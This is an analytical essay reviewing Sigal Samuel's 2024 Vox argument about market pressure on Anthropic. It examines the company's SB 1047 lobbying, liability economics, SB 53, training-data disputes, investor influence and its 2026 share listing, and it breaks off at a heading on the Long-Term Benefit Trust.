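# Sigal Samuel's 2024 Vox essay on Anthropic and market pressure

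## What the essay argues

The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote the essay *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* for the Future Perfect section of the news site Vox, which published it on August 5, 2024. The essay is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and presents itself as the safety-minded company in its industry. Samuel argues that competition and the need for investors' money and training data pull even Anthropic away from its principles, and that only government can change the incentives.

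One of Samuel's examples is Anthropic's resistance to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kelsey Piper, Samuel's colleague at the time, also covered it. In June, Piper (2024) argued in *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* that its safety requirements were not unnecessarily onerous, because she sides with the researchers who think powerful AI may well prove catastrophic. In July, Piper (2024) interviewed the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Vox also ran a joint piece by Piper, Samuel and Dylan Matthews. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recommended that piece to readers who wanted the bill explained.

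### Why a safety company builds frontier models

All of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Samuel writes that they left in part because of differences over safety culture, and in 2021 they started a company meant to build AI more responsibly. They worry about the technology but still build its most advanced versions, which the industry calls frontier models, because Anthropic says some dangers show up only at scale.

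*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the technical case for that answer. It gives examples of abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Someone who studied only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the skill, and a harmful skill could appear in the same way.

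This is a good reason to have large models to study, but a weaker reason to sell them. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that research needs the development of large models "or at least access to" them, and they wanted governments to subsidise computing for academics, who have much less incentive to commercialise what they build. A safety company moves from studying models to selling them mostly to pay for training them, and Samuel's argument starts with that expense.

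### The argument in steps

Put in order, her reasoning runs like this:

1. Frontier models cost huge sums to train.
2. The money comes from investors, in Anthropic's case Amazon and Google among them, who want a quick return.
3. Rivals keep releasing models, so a company that holds one back for more testing loses ground.
4. Companies therefore bend, including those whose leaders mean well.
5. No company can fix this alone, so government has to change the incentives for all of them.

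The premise about cost has held up. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues estimated that training a frontier model cost $1 million to $10 million. Two years later, SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Piper assumed the biggest firms would spend that much.

Samuel sorts the pressures into incentives to keep building and deploying models, to gather everyone's data, and to raise money. Building and fundraising fit the chain above. Data fits less well, because a company with no competitors would still need enormous amounts of text and be tempted to take it from writers and publishers without asking, though competition makes the temptation worse. "Ethically", in her title, also covers much more than preventing catastrophes, so a reader can accept her complaint about data without learning whether Anthropic would release a dangerous model.

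Samuel's best evidence that good intentions don't protect a company is a 2023 remark by Jack Clark, Anthropic's own policy chief. Clark said he was sceptical of corporate governance because the incentives of corporations, including Anthropic, are badly warped. This is a striking admission from an executive, but it only describes the direction of the incentives and leaves open how far a determined company can resist them.

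Samuel's essay is ambiguous throughout between a stronger and a weaker claim. Its headline claim is the stronger one, that a company cannot both advance the state of the art in AI and truly put safety and ethics first. Most of the evidence supports the weaker one, that markets push AI companies away from safety, though a company may resist at a cost. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that assigns the essay in its courses, introduces it to students in the weaker form. It tells them that market pressure "can override" ethical commitments and that voluntary corporate governance alone cannot solve coordination problems.

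### What Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022

Samuel draws support from the same Anthropic paper that explains why large models are worth studying. The paper also describes a commercial pressure, and its long list of contributors includes Clark and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. It came out about a year before Anthropic released Claude, when they had not yet fully felt that pressure themselves.

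The paper begins with scaling laws. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, so a company can estimate how much a bigger training run will reduce that error. In the paper's phrase, this "de-risks" the investment. But nobody can use the curve to predict which skills the model will have, including harmful ones. The predictable drop in error attracts investment, even though the uncertainty about skills makes the consequences of release hard to foresee.

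Ganguli and colleagues name three motives for going ahead anyway: economic gain, new research that depends on large models, and prestige, which helps an institution recruit researchers and sell its other services. Together, they write, these create "strong incentives to develop, disclose, and even deploy large generative models despite high uncertainty". Their evidence is a timeline showing that, about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, developers in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced a burst of models of similar size. The timeline shows how fast rivals followed, but not how much of the rush was commercial and how much was researchers copying a result that worked.

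Their remedies are more varied than Samuel's. They thought that if models kept growing, it might be prudent to look for governance structures that "alter the incentives of private sector actors". They expected a mix of soft regulation (voluntary best practices) and hard regulation (those practices written into standards and law). They also proposed steps a company could take without any law. It could attack its own models before release to find harms, submit to an oversight body with the power to censure it publicly, or let some board members represent civil society or academia instead of the profit motive. Anthropic later tried something similar to the board proposal with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

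The paper supports the pressure claim about as well as insider testimony can. It fits poorly with the impossibility claim, because it describes the incentives as strong and dangerous but also says that interventions, several of them private, could change the situation.

### How much safety a lead can buy

An example with invented figures helps show which quantities determine whether a company can afford to resist market pressure.

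Suppose a company spends $150 million to train a model that customers will want for twelve months. The company earns $40 million a month above its running costs while no rival has anything as good, and $10 million a month once a rival catches up and prices fall. With a six-month lead, it earns 6 × 40 + 6 × 10 = $300 million, which leaves $150 million for safety after the cost of training. It could spend all of that on testing, or delay the release by 3.75 months and give up $40 million a month, and still break even.

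If the lead shrinks to two months, the earnings are 2 × 40 + 10 × 10 = $180 million. That leaves $30 million of room, or about three weeks of delay. A one-month lead leaves no room. In this simple model, the impossibility claim is therefore true for a company one month ahead but not for one six months ahead.

Now let the company with the two-month lead consider a two-month delay:

| | Rival releases on time | Rival also delays two months |
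|---|---|---|
| Company releases on time | $30 million profit | $90 million profit |
| Company delays two months | $50 million loss | about $30 million profit |

If an AI company delays a model's release alone, it loses its head start and makes less money. If its rival also delays and the whole market moves back by two months, the company earns what it would have earned anyway and has a better-tested model. But whatever the rival does, the company makes more by not delaying, and the same is true for the rival. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they all held back.

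Anthropic has since described its own position in nearly these terms. In a later post, which *Akash's Shortform* quotes at length, the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that whoever carries on while the others pause "could inherit the lead", and that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. Akash, an AI policy commentator, had already concluded that a leading lab that became seriously alarmed could do little to end the race except go to the government.

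### The reply that competition leaves room

The most direct reply to Samuel came that same month from a critic within the AI safety community, who said bluntly that her thesis is wrong. The critic argued that AI is plainly not so competitive a market that every company making a trade-off for safety ends up bankrupt and irrelevant, and that Anthropic's leaders have their own beliefs, some of which give them reason to make such trade-offs. The critic also objected that Samuel gathers things that sound bad without asking what Anthropic gives up for safety or how it compares with other frontier companies. However, the critic agreed with her that Anthropic's policy advocacy looked bad.

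The critic is right about the economics. Every extra cost pushes a company out of the market only under something close to perfect competition, where profits fall to zero. An industry with a handful of frontier developers and real gaps between them is far from that.

Anthropic has to do more than survive, though, because its reason for existing requires it to stay at the frontier. If the company in the example spends its whole $150 million on safety, it breaks even but has nothing left for the next model, which will probably cost more. It can therefore spend only part of its profit on safety. Investors can make up the difference, and may be happy to for a while, but then the company owes them a return, which is step two of Samuel's argument.

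Much also depends on what "first" means. If putting safety first means that no amount of revenue can outweigh a doubt about safety, then no frontier developer qualifies, because, on the evidence of Anthropic's own paper, nobody knows everything a model can do before releasing it. Airlines and drug makers would fail that test too, so it is a strange complaint to make against AI companies in particular. If it means accepting serious losses when the danger is serious, a company might or might not do that, and one would have to check.

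The lack of a comparison with other companies weakens the essay more than the overstated headline does, because one company's failings aren't enough to show whether its leaders had a choice. Companies in the same market face roughly the same pressure. If they behave differently on safety, their leaders evidently have some choice. If they come to behave alike, however they started out, Samuel is closer to the truth than her critic allows.

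The claim about market pressure mostly holds up. Even the critic granted that a frontier AI company can't avoid being somewhat impure, since it has to take investment and train its models on data from the internet.

### What a law would change

Samuel concludes that government must change the incentives, and points to medicine and aviation, where American safety standards are enforceable. A rule that binds every seller would make them all delay together instead of one delaying alone. In the table, this turns the company's $50 million loss into a $30 million profit. The argument works as long as holding back alone is expensive, so it does not need the impossibility claim.

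Some of the incentives may already be less lopsided than Samuel suggests. Piper asked whether an AI assistant is more like a car, whose maker pays when an untested design kills people, or like a search engine, which American law largely shields from liability for what users find with it. She thought a developer whose model enabled a mass-casualty event would probably be liable already, and that SB 1047 mainly spelled out what reasonable precautions are. Wiener went further, telling Piper that existing liability is much broader than the bill's because anyone can sue under ordinary tort law, while the bill let only the attorney general sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil wanted broader liability, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that August, with developers paying for any harm their systems cause, foreseeable or not.

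Liability of this kind gives companies a financial reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra. A lawsuit also comes too late for the people harmed. These limits are the best argument for rules that apply before release, and the essay would be stronger if Samuel had developed that argument further.

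Such rules have their own drawbacks. Piper, who favoured the bill's approach, conceded that compliance can take up people's time and shift their effort towards proving that they are safe. The dispute continued two years later, when David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

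"Only government" is still too strong. The 2022 paper lists private measures, and the companies could in principle make a binding agreement if each could check that the others were complying. It also matters which government acts. Wiener told Piper that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving to Miami. But it wouldn't cover a developer abroad that never sold in California, and Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include labs in several countries stopping under the same terms.

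## Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047

Samuel wants government to change AI companies' incentives, and California was trying to do that in the summer of 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have put Anthropic and its rivals under the same rules, which a careful company that fears falling behind should want. Anthropic instead asked the legislature to remove much of the bill's enforcement. Samuel compared this to social media companies, which made voluntary commitments and then fought to keep those commitments out of the law. Anthropic's two letters about the bill only partly support her criticism.

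### The bill in July 2024

Anthropic was responding to the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill also covered models made by training a covered model further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It addressed very large harms, such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

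Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), its plan for preventing catastrophic harm. The SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe the tests for this in enough detail that outsiders could repeat them. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk. It had to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor annually.

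A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications and issue guidance that developers had to consider. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking any of the rules even if no one had been harmed, which people in the debate called pre-harm enforcement. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could order a model shut down or deleted only if it had already done harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

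The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) thought all this was modest. In its analysis of a slightly earlier version of the bill, it called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect and pointed out that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but it liked what it called the "safety core", the idea that developers should have something like a safety and security protocol (SSP), that the public should get honest information about it, and that companies should have an incentive to make it work. SSPs resembled Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had by then applied to two product launches and found a reasonable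 burden. The company also conceded Samuel's main premise two weeks before she published her essay. It did not believe that the private sector had "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks, and thought regulation had to supply them.

Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state could easily enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first attempt to apply it still exposed many ambiguities. It also worried that the Frontier Model Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models.

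The letter contains six major requests and nine minor ones. Anthropic wanted the legislature to:

- narrow pre-harm enforcement;
- make the quality of a company's SSP a factor in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether it had taken reasonable care;
- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
- drop a rule requiring uniform public prices for AI models and computing;
- drop a rule requiring cloud providers to check the identity of customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model;
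- narrow the protections for whistleblowers.

Anthropic's minor requests included extending the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days and removing any mention of perjury. The company promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

Samuel's summary of the proposal, "take no action until something has already gone terribly wrong", is inaccurate for the proposal as a whole but right about the case that worried her, a company whose precautions are plainly inadequate. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm if a company failed to write, publish or follow an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would have left the content of the SSP entirely to the company. A developer could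 have published a weak plan, followed it and described it honestly, and the state could not have acted until a catastrophe was imminent.

### Tegmark's two charges

In Samuel's essay, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic of wanting to gut the proposed regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. He said this was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States.

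The comparison overstates what SB 1047 required. Even the July version had no approval step. A developer would have designed and run its own tests, judged the results and released the model, and the state could have sued if the work was poor. A closer parallel would be a drug company that runs its own trials and can be sued if they turn out to be a sham. Anthropic's proposal was still serious, because it would have removed the state's power to sue over sham tests unless the company had lied about them, broken its own plan or created an imminent danger.

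The second charge came from Tegmark, who said that Anthropic had proposed amendments touching the remit of every committee in the legislature so that each would get another chance to kill the bill. He called this a cynical move out of Big Tech's playbook. One commenter in an online discussion of the essay thought this was its most interesting claim and worth looking into, because it would be pretty bad if true.

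There is little sign that Anthropic's letter was an attempt to delay the bill by sending it back to earlier committees. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had passed the bill on July 2 (Foley & Lardner, 2024), three weeks before Anthropic wrote. Anthropic addressed its letter to Appropriations and called it "the final committee", which would be odd if it hoped to send the bill back to the earlier ones. Its proposed amendments covered labour law, cloud computing and state agencies, but mostly because the bill did, and several only deleted provisions. According to the California Legislature's final text, the Assembly amended the bill on August 19 and August 22 and passed it on August 28. This does not establish what Anthropic intended, but the delay that Tegmark feared did not happen.

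### Whether liability deters enough

Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety and security protocol had materially contributed to it, even if a terrorist or other user had set it off. Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack someone planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer can't prevent it. But AI developers can train their systems to refuse, so Anthropic said they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

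The proposal is attractive because developers know more about their models than a new agency would, and they would profit from using that knowledge. They could change their methods as the research improved, without waiting for a regulator to catch up. Anthropic thought the proposal should also appeal to sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in and bear the consequences if they were wrong.

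The threat of liability is a weaker incentive when the damage could far exceed what a developer can pay. One reader of the letter gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion. If its model contributes to $1 billion of damage, the developer can pay, so the threat of liability gives it the right incentive. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay barely more than 1% of it.

This distorts the developer's decisions before any disaster happens. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and reduces the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $400 million to the public but only $5 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its $5 billion. A company guided by liability alone would not buy it. The gap between the public's benefit and the developer's grows with the size of the disaster, and the largest disasters are the ones the bill is meant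 to address.

Developers might learn to be careful from several smaller disasters before a large one happens, but nobody can count on that. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk and survive a claim for a large disaster. The other option is to penalise dangerous conduct itself, as the law does when it fines nuclear plant operators for unsafe practices even if nothing goes wrong.

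SB 1047's fines were a weak version of that answer. In the example, a developer with a $100 million model would save money by skipping the $50 million precaution and paying a $10 million fine. The fine on a billion-dollar training run could reach $100 million, which would start to matter. A lawsuit could also have forced a company to defend its SSP in court before anyone got hurt, which may have mattered more than the fine.

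Anthropic's forecasts made its position harder to defend. In its second letter, sent in August, it wrote that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. On those estimates, dangerous models could arrive before the rules. Setting up a competent agency also takes time, which is a reason to begin before the science is settled.

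### The August amendments

Wiener accepted many of the requests in mid-August. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes. The main ones compare with the July bill and with Anthropic's requests as follows:

| | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | After the amendments |
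|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | For any violation | For a missing or ignored SSP, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for imminent risk |
| Agency | New Frontier Model Division | No new agency | Existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main duties |
| SSPs | Filed with the Division | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
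| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Dropped | Required |

The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, and made the quality of a developer's SSP relevant to whether the developer had met that standard.

The amendments limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to keep penalties for companies that lied about their SSPs, but the amended bill allowed fines only if the lie led to harm or imminent risk. The Brookings Institution called the removal of pre-harm lawsuits the most significant amendment and said Anthropic had requested it.

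However, the Attorney General kept some power to act before harm occurred. Calvin explained that the amendments brought the rules on injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) closer to existing California law, which allows them against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He described this standard as high but possible to meet. The July text had allowed injunctions only after harm or when risk was imminent, so the amendments weakened one form of pre-harm enforcement but loosened the limits on another. Anthropic complained about this.

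In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said that he had accepted a number of very reasonable proposals, but not all of them. He told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he had changed the bill largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a budget deficit, and that he wasn't interested in passing a symbolic bill.

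In *AI #78*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, checked the new version against the letter. He found that Anthropic got three of its six major requests outright and most of two others, and lost only on identity checks for cloud customers. Of the nine minor requests, it got five outright and three in part, and lost on the reporting deadline. He later estimated that Anthropic got 75% or more of what it asked for, weighted by importance. Counting every request equally and each partial success as half gives 70%.

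People worried about AI were divided. Mowshowitz reported that the economist Samuel Hammond, who had thought the bill went too far, now called it very reasonable. Piper thought it was still better than no law, especially for whistleblowers, but that the latest changes hurt its core aim of overseeing extremely powerful systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the amendments "broke my heart", because the state could now use the law only after something really bad had happened. He overlooked the state's power to seek injunctions and to act on imminent risks, but he was right that obvious negligence alone no longer carried a fine.

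Some opponents thought Anthropic had won too few changes to the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill from the start, found the company's letter sensible. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he complained that the Frontier Model Division survived in all but name, since a state board and agency could still issue safety guidelines that would become rules in practice. He had also read Anthropic as proposing that a developer's SSP would largely determine whether it was liable. Under the amended bill, a court would weigh the SSP as only one of many factors, and Ball feared this would in effect make developers liable however careful they were.

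### The second letter and the veto

In an August 21 letter from Dario Amodei to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Anthropic now thought companies like itself could feasibly comply. It still disliked the injunctions, the binding rules for auditors, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections, but expected these to be manageable if the state used judgment.

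Jack Clark said publicly that the letter gave a view of the bill's costs and benefits and was not an endorsement. This was consistent with Anthropic's position in July, when it had promised support only if it got everything it asked for. It is still strange that Anthropic stopped short of an endorsement, because a company that thinks a bill's benefits probably exceed its costs, and that the risks are serious and near, has most of the reasons it needs to endorse it. Mowshowitz had urged Anthropic to support the bill publicly and said he would trust the company less if it stayed neutral.

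The letter still helped the bill's supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and opponents were predicting that it would cripple the industry, but Anthropic, which would have had to comply with it, said that it could. In response, one prominent opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic, and others warned that its customers would notice. This was a public form of the commercial pressure Samuel describes, and Anthropic had sent the letter despite the risk of provoking it.

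The amended bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to announcements from Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

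None of Anthropic's requests would have met that objection. If anything, they would have strengthened it, since the company had wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold and cover fewer models. The bill's supporters had given up fines for negligence partly to win over the governor, but he rejected the bill on other grounds.

### How good Anthropic's reasons were

Anthropic's best defence is that the science is immature, but this supports only some of what the company asked for. It is a good reason not to make developers specify repeatable tests before a months-long training run, since they may learn during the run which tests they need. The legislature accepted this and moved the requirement to before release. The immaturity of the science is a weaker reason to stop the state from challenging any safety and security protocol, however bad, because people who can't agree on the best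 precautions can often still recognise a plan with hardly any.

The Frontier Model Division might also have issued bad guidance. Courts and auditors tend to adopt guidance as their standard, and companies then put their effort into meeting it, so bad guidance could do more harm than the agency's defenders acknowledged. They argued that developers could always do more than the guidance recommended and would lose only time and attention to useless advice. Still, the risk of bad guidance was at least as much a reason to staff the agency well as to abolish it, and the amendments only moved the power to issue guidance elsewhere.

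Some of Anthropic's defenders doubted that self-interest explained its lobbying at all. Anthropic already had an RSP and was perhaps better prepared to comply than any of its competitors, so a tough law might have improved its position. This is a fair objection to the crudest version of Samuel's account, since a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have backed the July bill. But a company can also resist regulation because it values its freedom of action, even when the rules would hurt its competitors more.

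The lobbying is consistent with the pressure claim but doesn't prove it. Anthropic said the market gave companies too little reason to be careful, then asked for a law that relied on liability, which gives them too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Commercial interest would explain that request, and so would a sincere distrust of regulators who don't know the technology. The letters don't show which mattered more. But they are evidence against the impossibility claim, because a company that couldn't put safety before its interests would have had little reason to tell the governor that a law its main rivals opposed was probably worth having.

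### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced SB 53 to SB 1047 and its veto. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the new bill on September 8, 2025, saying that it still preferred federal regulation but that AI would keep advancing even without agreement in Washington. According to KQED (2025), Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, and it did so without the reservations it had in 2024. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

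SB 53 closely resembles the first part of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline that Anthropic requested in 2024 and the legislature refused. But the law does not include the other part of the proposal, extra liability for a developer whose poor safety protocol contributes to a catastrophe.

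One can read this as Anthropic getting the weaker law it wanted. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, roughly reflects that view. Anthropic's August 2024 letter also supports it. In the letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval, and said the law should add "harder incentives". A year later, it endorsed a bill that had dropped the main incentive it had proposed.

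The more favourable reading is that Anthropic backed binding rules once it thought they would work, before any other large developer did. A company that publishes a safety protocol voluntarily can stop when competition gets harder, but SB 53 requires it to keep publishing. The stronger SB 1047 was no longer an option, since Newsom had vetoed it even after the legislature weakened it. This is a good defence of the 2025 endorsement, but a weaker one of the July 2024 letter, which Anthropic sent two months before the veto, when SB 1047 could still have become law.

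## Training data, investors and control of the company

Besides Anthropic's lobbying, Samuel objected to how the company gets its training data and its money. Court cases since 2024 support her objection about data more strongly than her own examples did. Her worry about investors has held up less well, because Anthropic has given them almost no formal control. But the company has also taken on enormous bills that it can pay only if its business keeps growing.

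### Scraping

AI companies need enormous amounts of text, and Samuel points out that the people who wrote it generally don't like companies using it without their consent. Asking each of them would take time, and many would want payment. A company that asks falls behind one that takes the text without asking, and any lawsuit against the second company comes years later.

One of her examples is the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. It includes subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos, although YouTube's rules forbid outsiders to collect its material automatically. Anthropic had used the Pile, and responded that it did not build the dataset. Anthropic may therefore not have broken YouTube's rules itself, but it benefited from the subtitles without the agreement of the people who made the videos.

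Samuel also quoted Matt Barrie, chief executive of Freelancer.com, which connects freelancers with clients. Barrie called Anthropic "the most aggressive scraper by far", meaning that its software copied pages from the site in bulk. Barrie said the copying slowed the site, hurt its revenue and continued after Freelancer objected, so Freelancer blocked the software.

An operator of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, reported similar trouble. A scraper using the name of Anthropic's scraper had crashed several servers and taken up more than ten hours of the operator's time, though the operator wasn't certain that Anthropic was behind it. LessWrong wanted AI models to learn from its posts, so it complained but didn't block the scraper, and the problem eased.

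The critic who rejected Samuel's thesis initially thought scraping was a small matter, but conceded after reading the LessWrong account that it was probably a substantial problem for many sites. The critic still said that it had no bearing on catastrophic risk. That seems right, because a company can treat website owners badly and still refuse to release a dangerous model. Scraping is also weak evidence for the pressure claim. Competition may explain why a company won't pay for text, but it hardly explains crashing a forum, since a developer can slow its scraper down at almost no cost.

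### Pirated books

Better evidence came from a lawsuit that several authors filed in August 2024, the month of Samuel's essay. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but he ordered a trial over the pirated copies. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible book, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

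Downloading books from pirate libraries was worse than the scraping, because those libraries never had the right to distribute the books. A scraper copies pages that their owners have put on the open web, and the dispute is over how it copies them and what the company does with the text. Someone else built the Pile, but Anthropic downloaded these books itself.

Anthropic had a lawful alternative to piracy. It later bought millions of used books, cut off their spines and scanned them, which Alsup also considered fair use. He noted that the company had at first preferred piracy to what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". This is the kind of corner-cutting that Samuel predicted, and the punishment was bearable, since the settlement came to less than an eighth of what Anthropic raised from investors that same month. Young companies have little financial reason to wait for permission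 if they expect to be rich by the time anyone sues.

The settlement did not resolve the dispute over scraping. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, and in September 2026 a San Francisco judge let three of Reddit's five claims proceed.

### Synthetic data

Companies would have less reason to take people's writing if they could train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. Samuel wrote that this "doesn't look promising". There was good reason for doubt in 2024, because when researchers trained several generations of a model, each on the previous one's output, rare material dropped out and the quality fell.

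Her judgement now looks wrong, because developers found ways to select useful output. They can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful attempts. They can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude, and of training their own models on the results. If the accusation is true, the companies must have considered the data useful. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, a complaint much like the one about YouTube's subtitles.

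Synthetic data has not removed the temptation Samuel described. The stronger model that generates the data must first be trained on something else, and automatic checking works much better for code than for history or fiction.

### What Amazon and Google could demand

An investor could use formal power, such as votes or a board seat, to order a company to release a model early or to replace the people who refuse. It could also hint that it won't contribute to the next funding round, which is a serious threat to a company whose next model will cost more than its last.

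In 2024, Amazon and Google had almost no formal power over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March and invested another $4 billion in November. Google had invested $500 million and committed a further $1.5 billion. Neither had a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. Samuel's critic added that neither had guaranteed access to Anthropic's models, whereas OpenAI might have to share a model with Microsoft even if OpenAI thought the model was unsafe.

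Competition authorities mostly left the deals alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It also dropped its inquiry into Amazon because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so that decision did not depend on how much influence Amazon had. The US Federal Trade Commission ended its study of such partnerships in January 2025 with a report in which staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud suppliers and could give the suppliers sensitive information. These authorities were looking at competition, so their decisions don't rule out that an investor could influence a safety decision.

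Investors' soft power is harder to rule out. In a 2025 message to staff about taking money from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of future investment could make an investor's wishes harder to resist. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and holding firm if investors made demands. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

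Anthropic asked for SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers to be dropped. The checks mattered far more to Amazon than to Anthropic, and one critic of Anthropic sees Amazon's influence in the request. The request is consistent with that accusation, but it doesn't show that Amazon asked Anthropic to make it.

### The stock market listing

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. On November 19, 2026, it listed its shares on the Nasdaq after selling a record $81.3 billion of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the same time, it sold more shares privately to business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs.

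Some of these partners have several kinds of leverage. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the new shares. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares. It had also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions, and Zinner found that the purchase reduced that maximum to $10 billion.

Anthropic's financial commitments may now put more pressure on it than any investor does. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take almost twelve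 years of revenue to cover that total. The company can meet these commitments only if it grows quickly, which requires models that customers want, and it would still owe the lease payments if it held a model back for safety.

Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for some months, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand even before the listing and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

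### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

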